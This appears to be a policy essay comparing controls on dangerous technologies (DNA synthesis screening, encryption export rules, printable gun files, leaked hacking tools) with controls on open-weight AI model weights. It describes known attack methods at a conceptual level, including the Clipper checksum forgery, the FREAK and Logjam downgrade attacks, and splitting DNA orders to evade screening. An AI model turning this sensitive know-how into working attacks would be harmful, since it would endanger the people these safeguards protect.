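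Nucleic acid synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and to software that private groups developed a few years later. AI has since become one of the main reasons given for making screening compulsory. An AI model might help someone plan an attack, but that person would still need physical material, and screening applies whichever model they used, even an open-weight one. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

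In 2024 the United States made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research funding, but in May 2025 the White House ordered agencies to revise or replace those rules. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software verified by NIST, the government's standards institute. It must also check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

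The policy's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both publicly and privately funded customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, also reports concerns from two biosecurity researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could evade the length threshold by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without ordering DNA made from scratch.

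Coverage matters because laboratories can copy DNA, and a single order that gets through may be enough. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 percent screened, and 90 percent of those caught a dangerous order, someone who chose a supplier at random would face a 72 percent chance of detection. Someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen would face almost no chance of detection, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep it uncertain which suppliers screen.

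AI may weaken screening, because design tools can produce sequences that look unlike anything on the list. Google DeepMind has developed a way to watermark AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can recognise their origin, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. Watermarks could help suppliers clear legitimate orders faster, but someone with bad intentions would use a tool that doesn't add them.

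Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, have also created a legacy stock. The new policy requires machines to refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But 王 reports that this applies only to new machines, so the policy grandfathers every machine already in a laboratory. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for the old ones. Those machines wear out and need chemical supplies, which regulators could also control.

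*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes work on similar rules in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. That would be more likely if the standards covered the whole American market, which would take an act of Congress. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department regulate DNA synthesis, and the House has its own bill. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026, and both will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027.

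## Encryption software after its release in the 1990s

Encryption software runs on an ordinary computer, and anyone who has a copy can make another. When the United States tried to contain it in the 1990s, the government could not collect the copies, and the software needed no scarce input, such as ammunition or refrigerant, that the government could cut off.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. With strong encryption, trying every possible key would take longer than the universe has existed. For most of the twentieth century the main users of encryption were armies, diplomats and spies, and American agencies relied on reading other countries' messages. The State Department therefore kept encryption software on its Munitions List, which consisted mostly of weapons. Exporting anything on the list required a licence, which was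 hard to get for software the government couldn't easily break, as Zimmermann explained in *Author's preface to the book* (1995). Americans could still share encryption freely with one another.

### How PGP spread

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") to encrypt email. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key that decrypts it, so people can write to each other securely without first meeting to exchange a secret. Zimmermann hurried because a Senate bill in early 1991 called on makers of communications systems to give the government access to unencrypted messages. He missed five mortgage payments while he finished the program.

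In June 1991 Zimmermann gave PGP to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, a network that political activists used all over the world. The other posted it to Usenet, an international system of discussion groups, and to bulletin boards around the country. Zimmermann had asked for the Usenet post to be marked "US only". In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalls thinking that this tag controlled where the post went, when it was only advisory. Volunteers from around the world helped him improve the program, and in September 1992 they released a second version in about ten languages.

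US Customs opened a formal investigation in early 1993, which brought PGP a great deal of publicity but did not remove the copies already abroad. On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney's Office in San Jose announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the Usenet posting, and gave no reason. One of its prosecutors, William Keane, warned against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export", as McCullagh (1996) reported to a mailing list the next day.

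The export rules were much looser for code printed on paper than for code on a disk. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a diskette containing the source code (the human-readable form of a program) from Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The government had already cleared the book, which had sold more than 1,500 copies abroad, but it classed the diskette as a defence article. Karn challenged the decision in court and lost.

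Zimmermann used the same loophole and published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, activists bought the code of version 5 in 12 printed volumes, took the 6,000 pages to Norway and scanned them, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work. The scanning gave businesses and universities abroad a legally exported copy, which mattered to them, although a copy of the downloadable program had already turned up on a Dutch server.

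### Clipper and key escrow

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow, in which people would get strong encryption and the government would hold spare keys. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had designed a telephone chip called Clipper. Federal agencies would store each chip's key and release it to investigators who had legal authority for a wiretap. The White House (1993) said the plan gave agencies no new power to listen to calls. The government adopted Clipper as a standard in February 1994, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005).

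AT&T made the only telephone encryption device that used the Clipper chip, according to the Crypto Museum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the chip. Clipper sent a block of data with each call so that investigators could identify the right key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected this block from forgery. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then use Clipper's encryption without giving the government the information it needed to identify the key.

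The administration tried key escrow again in 1996, this time with private companies holding the keys. Exporters could generally sell only encryption with 40-bit keys. The government offered to let them sell 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later ones. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop key recovery. But the OECD declined to endorse key escrow in May 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October.

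For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute to find out why key escrow failed. They conclude that the decisive factor was the software industry's argument that foreigners would not buy products to which the US government held the keys. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's top lawyer, told them that nobody had examined this argument very closely. An industry survey in 1993 found 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones, so buyers did have alternatives. About a dozen interviews conducted nearly 25 years later can't settle the question, and one former NSA official gave more credit to the court cases.

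### Code as speech

The best known of those cases began when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a short encryption program and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, arguing that the First Amendment protects source code as it protects a scientific paper.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. She later held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before publishing) because they set no time limit for decisions and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Patel found the new rules also unconstitutional, but the government won a stay while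 it appealed.

An appeals court upheld her ruling in May 1999, then withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's case never produced a binding precedent, although it is famous for establishing that code is speech. In April 2000, a different appeals court held that source code is protected speech in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. Publishers of gun files have since made similar claims.

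In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a technical review. Anyone could post source code online if they notified the government. Some licensing rules survive, but they no longer keep strong encryption out of ordinary products.

### Did the controls fail?

The controls failed to keep PGP inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann had written it alone, using methods from the open academic literature, and any foreign user could pass it on. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann recalls that Robert Morris, a retired NSA official, told him in 2004 that the agency had worried most that PGP's source code would teach many people to write strong encryption. Recovering copies would not have taken back what people had already learned from the code.

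But the NSA was always more concerned about the products that everyone used than about PGP. Baker said the agency would gladly have let hobbyists and small firms write encryption if large companies had stayed out, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. PGP was also very hard to use, and few people used it. The controls had a real effect on the widely used products. Manufacturers were supposed to make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners, but often made only the weak one.

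The difference in strength was enormous because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for about $250,000 that tested roughly 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

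Web browsers with encryption appeared around 1995, so most foreign users of American browsers had weak protection for about five years. From the late 1990s banks could get special certificates that let export browsers switch to 128-bit encryption, and in 1999 the government extended this to online shops and insurers. The controls therefore did delay strong encryption, but the delay was fairly short and mainly affected ordinary customers, while a criminal willing to learn PGP could have strong encryption throughout.

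Ian Grigg, quoted in Muffett's *The PGPi scanning project*, was more sceptical, calling the relaxation "a tactical withdrawal from ground that wasn't sustainable." There is some evidence that the agencies still had other ways to read encrypted traffic. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having broken a widely used 1,024-bit form of encryption on private corporate networks.

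### Export-grade settings in 2015

The controls also left behind their own legacy stock. To comply with them, programmers in the 1990s had added weak "export-grade" modes to the protocol that protects web connections. Browsers and servers agree on a mode at the start of each connection. Nobody needed the weak modes after 2000, but many servers kept them for compatibility with old software, and most administrators probably never noticed.

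In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker sitting between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening request so that it asks for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key, which can be broken by finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. The browser should reject a key of a type it did not request, but bugs in several popular programs made them accept it. The attacker then factors the key to read the traffic. By 2015 factoring such a key took hours and cost as little as $100, according to Feisty Duck, a security publisher. Many servers reused the same weak key for a long time, so an attacker could factor it once and use the result repeatedly.

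The NSA and White House websites and the FBI's tip page were among the vulnerable sites, according to *Attack of the week* (2015). Internet scans reported in Censys' *The FREAK Attack* showed that 36.7 percent of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable when researchers disclosed the flaw, but this soon fell to 6.5 percent. Most of these sites belonged to a few content delivery networks, such as Akamai, which could switch off the old mode on huge numbers of servers at once. Among the million most popular sites, where individual administrators made more of the decisions, the share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent.

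Logjam, which researchers disclosed two months later, exploited another export-grade mode. This mode used Diffie–Hellman, in which both sides share a large prime p and a number g. One side picks a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The other picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Both can then compute gᵃᵇ mod p, while an eavesdropper first has to recover a or b. The export version limited p to 512 bits.

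Adrian and colleagues realised that most of the work of breaking a Diffie-Hellman key exchange depends only on the prime, p, and that very few servers had chosen their own. Of the vulnerable popular sites, 82 percent used the same prime, and a second prime brought the total to 92 percent. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. The attack also relied on a flaw in the protocol. The server signs its numbers but not the name of the mode it has chosen, so an attacker can pass off an export-grade reply as a normal one. Among the million most popular sites, 8.4 percent of those with encryption were vulnerable, 15 years after the government stopped requiring weak modes.

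Browser makers responded by refusing short primes. This protected their users even on websites that nobody fixed, because a server can use a weak mode only if the browser accepts it. The response is a good example of controlling a complement. It was quick because a few companies make nearly all browsers.

### Devices, service providers and hacking

Once strong encryption was legal and free, governments concentrated on the places where messages exist unencrypted, including the devices themselves. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after paying outsiders to unlock the phone.

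Police can also hack devices remotely. In 2020 French investigators secretly installed software on phones from EncroChat, an encrypted messaging company with many criminal customers, and copied the messages without breaking the encryption. Europol later counted more than 6,500 arrests from the operation. Hacking doesn't weaken other people's encryption, but it depends on security flaws that the police have reason to keep secret. Other people can find and use the same flaws.

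The third approach is to make demands on companies that hold data for their users. The leading dispute is over Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys to iCloud backups, photos and notes on the user's devices, so Apple can't read the data even with a warrant. Britain gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to maintain its ability to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users.

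For almost two years the British government refused to confirm that it had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, ruled that confirming the notice would do no harm, as Martin reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). The government says that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." Apple argues that the law doesn't let ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than it needs to, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, but is likely to hear that question in the first half of 2027, together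 with a challenge from Privacy International and other campaigners. It has refused to let WhatsApp take part, according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders*.

Even here there is a legacy stock, because Apple says it cannot switch the setting off for British users who already have it, as only their devices hold the keys. It plans to give them a period in which to switch it off themselves if they want to keep their iCloud accounts, but had set no deadline by mid-November 2026. Apple can impose this condition because it runs the servers. It could not do the same to someone who encrypts files with a separate program before uploading them, and no company has similar control over old copies of PGP.

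### How encryption loses its value

Nobody has recalled the PGP of the 1990s, and its source code is still online. But in *Where to find OpenPGP implementations*, Zimmermann tells people not to use it. The software has lost most of its value because researchers long ago broke MD5, the method it used to make signatures hard to forge, and because its keys and messages no longer work with modern versions.

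Early PGP keys have also become less secure with age. In the mid-1990s PGP offered RSA keys of 512, 768 and 1,024 bits and described the longest as "military" grade. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020, but it was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to graphics chips.

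The work needed to factor a number n with the best published method for ordinary computers grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

Applied to the new record, this gives the following rough comparison.

| RSA key | Work compared with the 896-bit record |
|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1/250,000 |
| 768 bits | 1/40 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times |

Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Breaking a key also exposes old messages. PGP encrypts each message with a fast cipher that nobody is publicly known to have broken, but it encrypts that cipher's key with RSA and sends it with the message. Anyone who recorded a message in 1994 and can now factor the recipient's RSA key can read it.

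Ordinary computers cannot break longer RSA keys using published methods, but a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and Diffie–Hellman at any practical key length. In 2024 NIST published replacements designed to resist quantum computers, and governments advise organisations to move to them. Two of these, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

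On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by one of its AI models, on some related lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break either standard. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue the move. That week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), American officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

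As far as is publicly known, ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain secure, as do modern ciphers with long keys, which quantum computers weaken much less than they weaken RSA. RSA with 2,048-bit keys still protects against attackers with ordinary computers, but it is a poor choice for anything that must stay secret for decades.

### Are model weights like encryption?

People who oppose restrictions on open-weight AI models often cite the encryption controls of the 1990s. The comparison is strong in one respect, because one government can't get a file back once people in many countries have copies. Gomes (2026) makes this point about weights in *The Open-Weight Paradox* and adds that restrictions can drive users to unsupervised channels. Foreign competition is also similar. American software companies warned in 1993 that customers would buy foreign encryption, and the leading open-weight models now come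 from China.

The comparison is much weaker for unreleased models. Zimmermann could write PGP alone, but only a few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, so a government has a realistic chance of controlling new releases. The largest models also won't run on a home computer, as PGP did in 1991. Gomes therefore favours controls built into chips, much as governments turned from encryption programs to devices and providers. Chips already sold without these controls would form their own legacy stock, but they at least age and become obsolete.

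The two technologies also do different things, so the case for letting everyone have strong encryption doesn't automatically extend to AI models. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. In 1996 the National Research Council concluded, in a report that Congress had ordered, that the benefits of its wide use outweighed the harms. AI models can find and fix security flaws, but they can also carry out attacks, as GLM 5.3 showed with the Firefox fixes.

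Delay may therefore be more useful for AI than it was for encryption. Holding back strong encryption for five years left ordinary people less secure, and society had little to prepare for because encryption's main effect was to protect people better. If a government could delay the release of a dangerous model's weights by even one year, software companies could use that time to find and repair the flaws that the model would exploit.

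## Gun blueprints and leaked hacking tools

Three harmful digital items spread as freely in the 2010s as PGP had in the 1990s: the plans for a printed pistol, a hacking tool stolen from the US government, and pirated copies of a security-testing program. Nobody could recall the copies, so governments and companies tried to control what people needed to use them or to protect possible targets.

### The Liberator files

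In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, posted the plans for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator on the website of his company, Defense Distributed. Anyone with a 3D printer could make the gun at home without a serial number or a background check.

Within days the State Department wrote to Wilson that the files might count as arms exports and that he should remove them while it decided. He took them off his own servers but doubted that anyone could remove them from public access, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. TheGunMag traces this count to Defense Distributed, which stood to benefit from a high one, and adds that Spain had the most early downloads. One surviving copy is enough to make more, so the exact number hardly matters. ABA Journal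 noted at the time that people had also posted the files abroad, where American authorities couldn't reach them.

Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015. In April 2018 the government was still arguing in court that printed guns threatened world peace, but it settled later that month, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). It agreed to let the company publish its files for printing guns and to change the Munitions List temporarily so that anyone could distribute them. Eight states and the District of Columbia then sued the government, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release on 31 July, the day before it was due.

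In 2020 the US government tried to move control of gun blueprints from the State Department to the Commerce Department. A court order delayed part of the transfer until April 2021, when an appeals court lifted the order (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). The Commerce rules still require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files where foreigners can download them.

In November 2018 New Jersey went further than the federal government and made it a crime to distribute printable gun files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed had spent that autumn mailing the files to customers on memory sticks. It put them back online in 2020, but now screens visitors and refuses foreigners and most people in New Jersey.

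The company argued that the New Jersey law violated its freedom of speech, a claim that Daniel Bernstein had made successfully for his encryption program. In February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected the company's case. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The court ruled against the company because it had said too little about its files for a judge to tell whether they were purely functional, and did not decide whether gun files are. The company had earlier turned down a chance to add the missing detail.

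Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to review the decision, and in September the Court told New Jersey to respond, as Edwards reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026). A victory for New Jersey would help states restrain publishers they can identify and locate, but it would not affect the copies of the Liberator that have been on foreign servers since 2013.

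### Serial numbers on parts

Lawmakers have had more ways to control physical gun parts than digital files. Many American "ghost guns" (homemade guns without serial numbers) have been built from kits of nearly finished parts. In 2022 ATF began treating many of these kits as firearms, so sellers had to add serial numbers and run background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025.

In 2017, police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes; in 2023, they sent nearly 27,500. Lieb (2026) notes in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that the Justice Department report with these figures did not give the number made with 3D printers. Eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns, and six more require serial numbers on them.

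California, which has regulated homemade guns since 2016, says the number of ghost guns its police recovered as crime guns fell 17 percent in 2025 and has fallen 37 percent since 2021. These figures, from *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026), imply a fall of about 24 percent from 2021 to 2024. The parts rules may have contributed to the decline. But gun homicides in California fell 19 percent in 2025, so the drop in ghost guns that year may simply reflect less gun crime.

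### Printers that refuse to print guns

A gun part made entirely on a home printer never passes through a shop that could check the buyer. In 2025 a New York bill proposed background checks for people buying 3D printers, and Manhattan's district attorney urged manufacturers to make their machines detect gun designs. In 2026 New York and California passed laws to require such detection. The software compares each design with known gun parts and blocks the printing of close matches.

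| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| Who judges whether blocking is feasible | a working group of experts | ASTM, a private standards body, and then the state justice department |
| Start of the sales ban | around mid-2029 if each step takes the full time allowed | mid-2030 if a standard exists by July 2027 and the state takes the full time allowed |
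| If blocking is not feasible | no rules until the group changes its mind | the state can stop checking for a standard in July 2029 |

The New York dates follow from the timetable in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026). The law also covers computer-controlled machines that cut parts from solid material. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) exempts gunsmiths with both state and federal licences.

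California's legislature weakened its bill before passing it. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) preserves an earlier version, which would have banned the sale of printers without blocking technology from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. The final law has no fixed start date and does not include that crime.

Both laws let owners keep their existing printers, as Morales notes of the California law in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (2026). The legacy stock is large. The Association of 3D Printing estimates that the number of printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. However, the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) forbids anyone to sell a printer without the blocking technology, with no general exception for used ones. Californians could apparently keep or give away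 an old printer but not sell it, much as Canadians can keep their handguns. The state may add exceptions later.

The main technical objection is that gun parts look like other objects. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that reliable detection is impossible because designers would disguise guns as hand drills, and that ASTM will never publish a standard. Physna, which develops shape-comparison software, says the technology is ready. Neither claim deserves much weight yet, since Stevenson is a long-standing critic and Physna is a likely supplier.

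Even fairly accurate software would block many harmless objects, because gun parts are a tiny share of what people print. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 95 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 percent of everything else. It would then block about 105 harmless jobs for each gun part it caught. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hanger, which could resemble a machine-gun conversion device. Mir also worries about privacy if printers send people's designs to a server for checking.

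Owners can also replace the software that runs many printers. The foundation said that California's proposal to make bypassing the block a crime would in effect outlaw independent open-source versions of that software, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. Dropping the criminal provision removed that threat to hobbyists but made the block easier to evade. DNA suppliers face a similar screening problem, but they inspect orders on their own premises, where customers can't change the software.

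Blocking could still stop a teenager who buys a printer and downloads a popular design. But the executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both laws, told Lieb that "it's not going to work". The New York working group should test blocking on real print jobs and publish the results before it recommends a standard, because a trial would be better evidence than either side's predictions.

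### EternalBlue: patching the targets

EternalBlue is an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer. The National Security Agency developed it to attack the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years and warned Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
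|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch for the versions of Windows it still supports |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry, which spreads using EternalBlue, begins encrypting files and demanding payment |
| 27 June | NotPetya, a more destructive attack, uses EternalBlue and other methods |

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Each copy tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, discovered this and registered the address the same day, which kept WannaCry from hitting more computers.

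Nobody seriously tried to recall EternalBlue, because a patch made recall largely unnecessary. A patched computer is immune to every copy. But owners had to install the patch themselves, and WannaCry struck 59 days after its release. Kaspersky, a security company, found that about 98 percent of the infected computers it saw ran Windows 7, for which a free patch had existed since March. Microsoft also issued an emergency patch for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting in 2014.

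Later measurements found many computers still unprotected:

- In 2018, about a year after WannaCry, the antivirus company Avast reported that 29 percent of Windows PCs still had the flaw.
- In 2019 the search engine Shodan found about a million machines that exposed the old file-sharing system to the internet. Some of these had probably been patched, while others sat unpatched behind company firewalls where Shodan couldn't see them.
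- In the same year Armis, another security company, estimated that 145,000 devices were still infected with WannaCry.

If every PC had the flaw in March 2017 and 29 percent still had it 14 months later, the vulnerable share halved about every eight months. At that rate, 0.5 percent would have remained after five years. The true decline was probably faster at first and slower later, because people who have ignored a patch for a year often keep ignoring it until the computer breaks. Even so, the stock of vulnerable computers shrank far faster than stocks of guns or CFC foam.

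NotPetya exposed a weakness in patching. Once inside a company, it also stole passwords, which let it spread to patched computers on the same network. If a company has 1,000 computers and each has a 99 percent chance of being patched, the chance that all are patched is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. The company almost certainly has at least one unpatched computer through which malware could enter, although it is still much safer than a company that has patched nothing.

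Owners also have to patch quickly, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In 2017 attackers needed the leaked tool to build WannaCry, even though Microsoft had published its patch a month before the leak. GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox suggest that AI models can now do some of the work of building an attack from the fix alone, which leaves owners less time to install it.

### Cobalt Strike: seizing the servers

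Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that companies use to test their own defences. It lets a tester control computers inside a network from a server outside it, as a real intruder would. The maker, Fortra, vets its customers, but criminals have used cracked copies of older versions to prepare ransomware attacks.

A cracked copy on a criminal's disk is out of reach, but to run an attack it needs a server that the victim's computers can contact. In March 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, obtained a federal court order in New York against these servers. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), they relied partly on copyright because the cracked copies contained altered code belonging to Microsoft and Fortra. The order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, who helped take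 the servers offline.

Police joined the crackdown through Operation Morpheus, a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. In the summer of 2024 investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86 percent) had gone offline by March 2025, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

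That month Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 percent in two years. ITPro specifies that this was the number observed daily, and that Fortra had also seized more than 200 malicious domains. Because the count covers copies in visible use, it can't include copies stored on disks, and it may miss servers that criminals have hidden well.

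A fall in a daily count doesn't necessarily mean that criminals set up fewer servers. On an average day,

servers visible = servers started per day × days each one stays up

If criminals start ten servers a day and each lasts 50 days, a scan finds 500. If takedowns shorten that to ten days, the scan finds 100, a fall of 80 percent, even though criminals are starting as many as before. Fortra also said it had cut the average time from detection to takedown to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide, so faster takedowns probably explain at least part of the actual fall. Faster takedowns are still useful, since an intruder who loses a server mid-attack may lose access to the victim.

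The 80 percent figure comes from a company with an interest in reporting success, and no outside researcher seems to have reproduced it. Recorded Future, which tracks attackers' servers, still ranked Cobalt Strike first among tools of its kind in 2024, though it could have kept that rank even if the number of servers had fallen sharply.

Some attackers switched to other tools. Microsoft reported in August 2022, seven months before the court order, that criminals and state hackers were adopting Sliver, a free program with similar functions. Others used Brute Ratel, a commercial rival that had also been cracked. This shift began before the takedowns, so they didn't cause it, but they gave criminals another reason to switch. Takedowns also work less well against Sliver because it is open source, so its developers can't accuse criminals of using an unlicensed copy. No public data show how much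 of the fall in Cobalt Strike use came from attackers moving to other programs, so the effect on attacks as a whole is unknown.

### Which lever worked

Attempts to remove the Liberator files failed, and nobody seriously tried to remove the two hacking tools. Patching did the most lasting good, because a patched computer stays immune to EternalBlue. Fortra and the police have to keep taking down servers, since a criminal who loses one can rent another the same day. It also helped that one company could write a fix for almost every target.

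Gun policy has no equivalent of a software patch, so it has to rely on controlling the complements to blueprints, and parts are a better choice than printers. A nearly finished gun frame has essentially one use, so a serial-number rule places little burden on other people. Millions of people use printers for ordinary things, and requiring printers to block gun designs would burden all of them to stop a few, most of whom could still use an old machine.

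## How software falls out of use, and whether model weights do

Most old software falls out of use without a takedown or a recall. People call software obsolete after any of four different changes, not all of which make it less capable.

| What changes | Example | What it reduces | Can a holder undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program no longer runs | A game for a discontinued console | Capability, completely | Usually, by conversion or emulation |
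| Its knowledge goes out of date | A satnav with a ten-year-old map | Capability on recent matters | Often, by supplying newer information |
| Better alternatives draw users away | A word processor from 1995 | Use only | By simply starting to use it again |
| Its targets get stronger | EternalBlue against patched computers | Capability against those targets | No, because other people control the targets |

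Patching worked well against EternalBlue, but it is less effective against an AI model that can find flaws, because the model will still find others after the first is fixed. To make the model useless for hacking, defenders would have to fix every flaw it can find, and patching cannot prevent many other harmful uses, such as fraud.

### Flash and Windows

Adobe Flash Player, a browser add-on, ran the games, animations and much of the video on the early web. W3Techs, which surveys websites, found Flash on 28.5 percent of them at the start of 2011 and 4.9 percent in April 2018. iPhones had never supported it, and browsers had become able to play video without it. In July 2017 Adobe announced that it would discontinue Flash at the end of 2020.

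Adobe also built a stop date into Flash Player. Versions released from June 2020 onwards checked the date and blocked Flash content from 12 January 2021. Within two weeks, updates to Chrome and Firefox had removed support for Flash, and Microsoft later released an update that deleted the copy supplied with Windows.

Adobe could add the stop date only to copies of Flash that still accepted updates. A railway depot in Dalian, in north-east China, lost its Flash-based work pages that January and restored them within about a day by installing an older version. South Africa's tax agency released its own browser so that people could keep filing Flash forms. Volunteers have written Ruffle, an emulator (a program that imitates another system) that plays many old Flash files in a modern browser. The stop date ended ordinary use within weeks, but people determined to keep using Flash could do so with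 some inconvenience.

Microsoft never disabled old versions of Windows. When support for Windows XP ended in April 2014, routine security updates stopped but the computers kept working. Three years later, a month before the WannaCry ransomware attack, the web-traffic firm Net Applications found XP on 7 percent of desktop computers. Windows 10 lost free support in October 2025. Figures from StatCounter, a similar firm, show that many owners switched away from it in the year before the deadline. Microsoft offered another year of security updates to home users who kept it.

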